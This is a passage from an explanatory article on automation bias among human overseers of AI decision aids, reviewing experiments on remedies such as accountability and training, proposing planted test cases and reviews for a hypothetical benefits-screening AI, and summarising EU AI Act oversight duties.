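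The on-screen prompt had no significant effect either. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive, right or wrong, so the prompt did not show them which directives to check. Ordering students to verify also had no significant effect.

Only the lesson about the two errors clearly helped, with students following an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives instead of 3.84. But the lesson also included the order to verify every directive, so the fairest comparison is with students who received only the order. They followed 3.31. Skitka reports that this difference was also significant, but the published means and standard deviations do not support this. The gap of 0.72 is about 1.5 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance, whereas the gap between 2.59 and 3.84 is three times its standard error. It is therefore uncertain how much the explanation of the errors added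 to the order.

| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Missing unannounced events | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering for accuracy | Less often | Less often | Students |
| Lesson about the two errors, with an order to verify | Less often | No significant change | Students |
| Similar training and prompts | No significant change | No significant change | Airline crews |
| Order to verify | No significant change | No significant change | Students |
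| "Verify" prompt | No significant change | No significant change | Students |
| Second person | No significant change | No significant change | Students |

Accountability is the only remedy in the table that reduced omission errors. But these results come from separate experiments, and nobody has tested accountability against the lesson or combined the two. An employer could reasonably use both, since the lesson is inexpensive.

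Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The student result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because after the lesson students still followed 43% of the wrong directives and missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else.

Similar training had no significant effect on the airline crews, which is harder to explain. The study may have been too small to detect an effect. A short lesson may also not change habits that pilots formed over years of using automation that was nearly always right. The students had just started using their aid, and they faced its wrong directives in the same session as the lesson. So the lesson can reduce commission errors among novices for at least about half an hour, but there is no good evidence that it would help experienced staff or still work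 a month later.

### Looking at the right data and still getting it wrong

Another kind of training lets people experience the aid's failures. Sterz and colleagues recommend it, citing experiments by Elin Bahner and colleagues in which an aid diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. People who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more than people who had only heard that it could fail. But some participants looked at the data that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and followed the diagnosis anyway.

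Accountability may do little about this last error, because it mainly gives people a reason to look, and the people who made this error had already looked. Someone who reads a gauge with the aid's diagnosis in mind may see what the diagnosis leads them to expect. They then see no reason to reconsider, even if they expect an interview. In the earlier model of checking, accountability raises *L*, the loss from an uncaught error, but not *q*, the chance that a check catches it.

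A review might not detect the problem either, because the overseer would honestly say that they had checked, and the log would show that they had opened the right screen.

Accountability is more likely to help someone who notices the contradiction but follows the aid anyway, since having to defend that choice might make them reconsider it.

Overseers who merely fail to take in what they see may need a different procedure. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing them the AI's output only after they have made up their own minds. They also cite research in which making people think about a case before the final decision partly countered the AI's influence, though people liked the system less. Forming a judgment first is only a partial remedy, since the pathologists described earlier did so and still sometimes gave up correct estimates for the AI's.

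A stricter version would require overseers to write down the decisive evidence, such as "cooling pressure: 3.1 bar, normal", before the aid shows its diagnosis. A reading is harder to overlook when overseers have to write it down than when they only have to open the screen that shows it. This version is untested, and it would not help with omission errors unless overseers also recorded readings when the aid gave no alert.

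### What overseers need before they can answer for errors

According to Sterz and colleagues, human oversight reduces risk only if the overseer meets four conditions:

- Causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it
- Epistemic access, or knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it
- Self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive
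- Fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and has no overriding reason to do otherwise

In one theoretical analysis, accountability is expected to help with self-control and encourage people to seek the knowledge they need. It could improve their intentions or, as with the override reports, make them worse. It does not give anyone causal power. The analysis was not tested in an experiment, but it fits the earlier cases of people taking the blame for what they could not control.

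Sterz and colleagues also argue that an overseer is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If that is right, an employer should make sure its overseers have all three before demanding explanations from them. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that "enough" knowledge or power is vague, and say they left it vague deliberately because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of control. An employer still needs to find out whether its own overseers have enough, and can use test cases to do so.

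Overseers also need to be able to see the errors they answer for. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone looks at the AI's performance over many cases and can have it retrained. A radiologist can correct one report but may not be able to tell that the AI is slowly getting worse, so it makes little sense to hold the radiologist accountable for that decline. The hospital should assign systemic oversight to someone who sees the aggregate figures.

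Gaube and colleagues describe increasingly demanding standards for oversight. The lowest requires people to take over when the AI fails. A higher standard requires them to detect its errors and decide whether to override it. The highest requires them to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones unchanged, ideally well enough that people and AI together outperform either alone.

### An example: an AI that screens benefit claims

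Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI to flag claims that look ineligible and give a reason for each flag. A caseworker then decides every claim and can open the full file. Refusing an eligible person because of a wrong flag would be a commission error, and paying an ineligible claim because the AI didn't flag it would be an omission error. Each caseworker decides 1,000 claims a month, or 50 a day, and the AI is wrong on 5% of them. All figures in this example are invented.

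The agency first times experienced caseworkers deciding claims without the AI. A full check takes eight minutes on average, and a caseworker has 400 minutes a day for claims, enough for 50 full checks.

If managers wanted 80 claims a day instead, and approving the AI's output unread took two minutes, caseworkers could fully check only 40, because 40 × 8 + 40 × 2 = 400 minutes. The other 40 would go through unchecked, however accountable the caseworkers felt. If the agency insists on 80, it should decide which 40 get a full check, perhaps all the flagged claims and a random sample of the rest, and it should not blame caseworkers for errors in the claims it told them not to check.

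The eight minutes should be an average, with no countdown on individual claims, so that a caseworker can spend 20 minutes on a difficult file. Managers can watch the team's total output but should not ask individuals to justify slow decisions. There is direct evidence that people check less when they must answer for their speed, while the evidence on deadlines is mixed. The daily budget is untested, although the arithmetic behind it is hard to dispute.

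Each caseworker's monthly 1,000 claims include 20 planted test cases, which are invented claims on which the AI's output is wrong. Ten carry a mistaken flag and ten lack a flag they should have. Caseworkers know the agency does this but can't tell which claims are invented. The software stops those claims before any letter or payment goes out.

Planted cases make caseworkers much more likely to hear about the errors they miss. Suppose the agency normally discovers one in 20 of those errors. A caseworker who approved everything unread would hear about 2.5 mistakes a month without planted cases and about 22 with them. In the model of checking, this has much the same effect as multiplying the penalty for an error by nine, without punishing anyone more severely. The planted cases take each caseworker 160 minutes a month, or 2% of their time.

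The agency should also give the planted cases to a few willing caseworkers with no time limit. If they catch only 70%, the files or the screen probably don't contain enough information to catch the rest, and the agency should not require 90% from everyone else.

Monthly scores are too unreliable for judging individuals. A caseworker who catches the errors in 12 of 20 cases scores 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 81%. After six months and 120 cases, the same score would have an interval of about 51% to 69%. The agency could use monthly scores as feedback and wait for the six-month record before judging anyone.

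The evidence for planted cases is indirect. Bahner and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail made people check more, but those failures came during training. In the experiment with reasoning puzzles, people who received feedback after every answer rejected more of the chatbot's errors, but they were also paid for accuracy.

A caseworker could get a perfect score on the planted cases, where the AI is wrong, by overruling it every time. To score wrongful overrides too, the agency randomly samples the real claims on which each caseworker overruled the AI. Someone from another team decides these claims again without seeing the AI's output, and a senior caseworker settles any disagreement.

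The agency should report the two scores separately, because combining them would hide a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. Wrongly refusing an eligible person may leave them unable to pay the rent, while wrongly paying an ineligible claim costs public money that the agency can sometimes recover. For the same reason, the agency should also separate wrongful overrides that led to a refusal from those that led to a payment.

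This feature is based on the logic of signal detection, but no one has tested whether seeing both scores improves caseworkers' decisions. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, likewise propose measuring how well overseers detect and override erroneous outputs. They add that organisations can make oversight effective only by repeatedly testing and revising it.

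Each month, a senior caseworker from another office reviews a caseworker's reasoning on ten claims. The reviewer picks the claims at random, including some on which the caseworker agreed with the AI. The two discuss each claim before either knows whether the decision was right. The reviewer mainly asks, "Which document could have shown that the AI was wrong, and what did it say?" and compares the answer with a log of the documents the caseworker opened.

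Before they start, caseworkers learn about the reviews and receive a short list of the documents that determine eligibility. The list matters because accountable people tend to give weight to irrelevant information, and a claimant's file contains a lot of it. The reviewer should have had no part in buying the AI and should not have shared an opinion of it with staff.

The flight task directly supports using the interview, but those students were certain to face questions about a session they had just finished, while a caseworker knows that any given claim has a 1% chance of coming up. One study of judgement without an aid asked people to justify randomly chosen decisions, and this changed neither their accuracy nor their strategy. Sampling may therefore weaken the effect a lot, and the agency should not assume that ten claims a month are enough.

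The agency could test the reviews by introducing them at half its offices, chosen at random, and giving the other half the same accuracy goal and planted cases but no interviews. Comparing the two groups' errors on the planted cases would measure the effect of the reviews. It would also help settle whether the interview or the goal made the difference in the flight task, this time using real caseworkers instead of students.

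### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to mention automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers, which develop high-risk AI systems, to design them for human oversight. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use those systems. Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for public benefits, so the benefits agency would be a deployer.

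Under Article 14, as Sterz and colleagues quote it from the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, the system must enable overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs all of them in full.

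The point about staying aware closely resembles the lesson Skitka's team gave students, which did not reduce omission errors. Its wording also fits these errors poorly, because it warns about relying on the system's "output", and an overseer who misses an unflagged claim may have had no output to rely on. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the law singles out automation bias when hindsight bias, exhaustion and poor motivation can also undermine oversight.

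Article 14 also has a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is important because the pairs in the student experiment worked side by side and did no better than individuals.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The wording is the same in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026. Requiring authority is a sensible protection against blaming people who had no power to intervene. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. These logs would help the agency review caseworkers'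 checking only if they record which documents caseworkers opened as well as what the AI recommended.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including the benefits AI, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that high-risk systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though the Act is stricter about systems for public authorities.

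Providers and deployers already have a related duty concerning the AI literacy of their staff. From 2 February 2025, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the European Union weakened this duty in July 2026. They must now take measures to support the development of literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. An employer could meet part of this duty inexpensively with a short lesson about the two errors, which has better evidence behind it than an instruction to be careful.

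Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies what overseers should answer for, who should review them or how long they should have for each case. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An agency could therefore appoint trained caseworkers with full authority to overrule the AI and still question them every week about their speed.

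A caseworker with two minutes per claim might argue that she lacked the "necessary support", or that oversight under such conditions did not meet Article 14's requirement to be effective. The Act does not define "effective", and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to interpret it. Langer and colleagues say effective oversight depends partly on time and resources, and a court could agree. Until one does, or a technical standard sets a minimum, the employer decides the time target.
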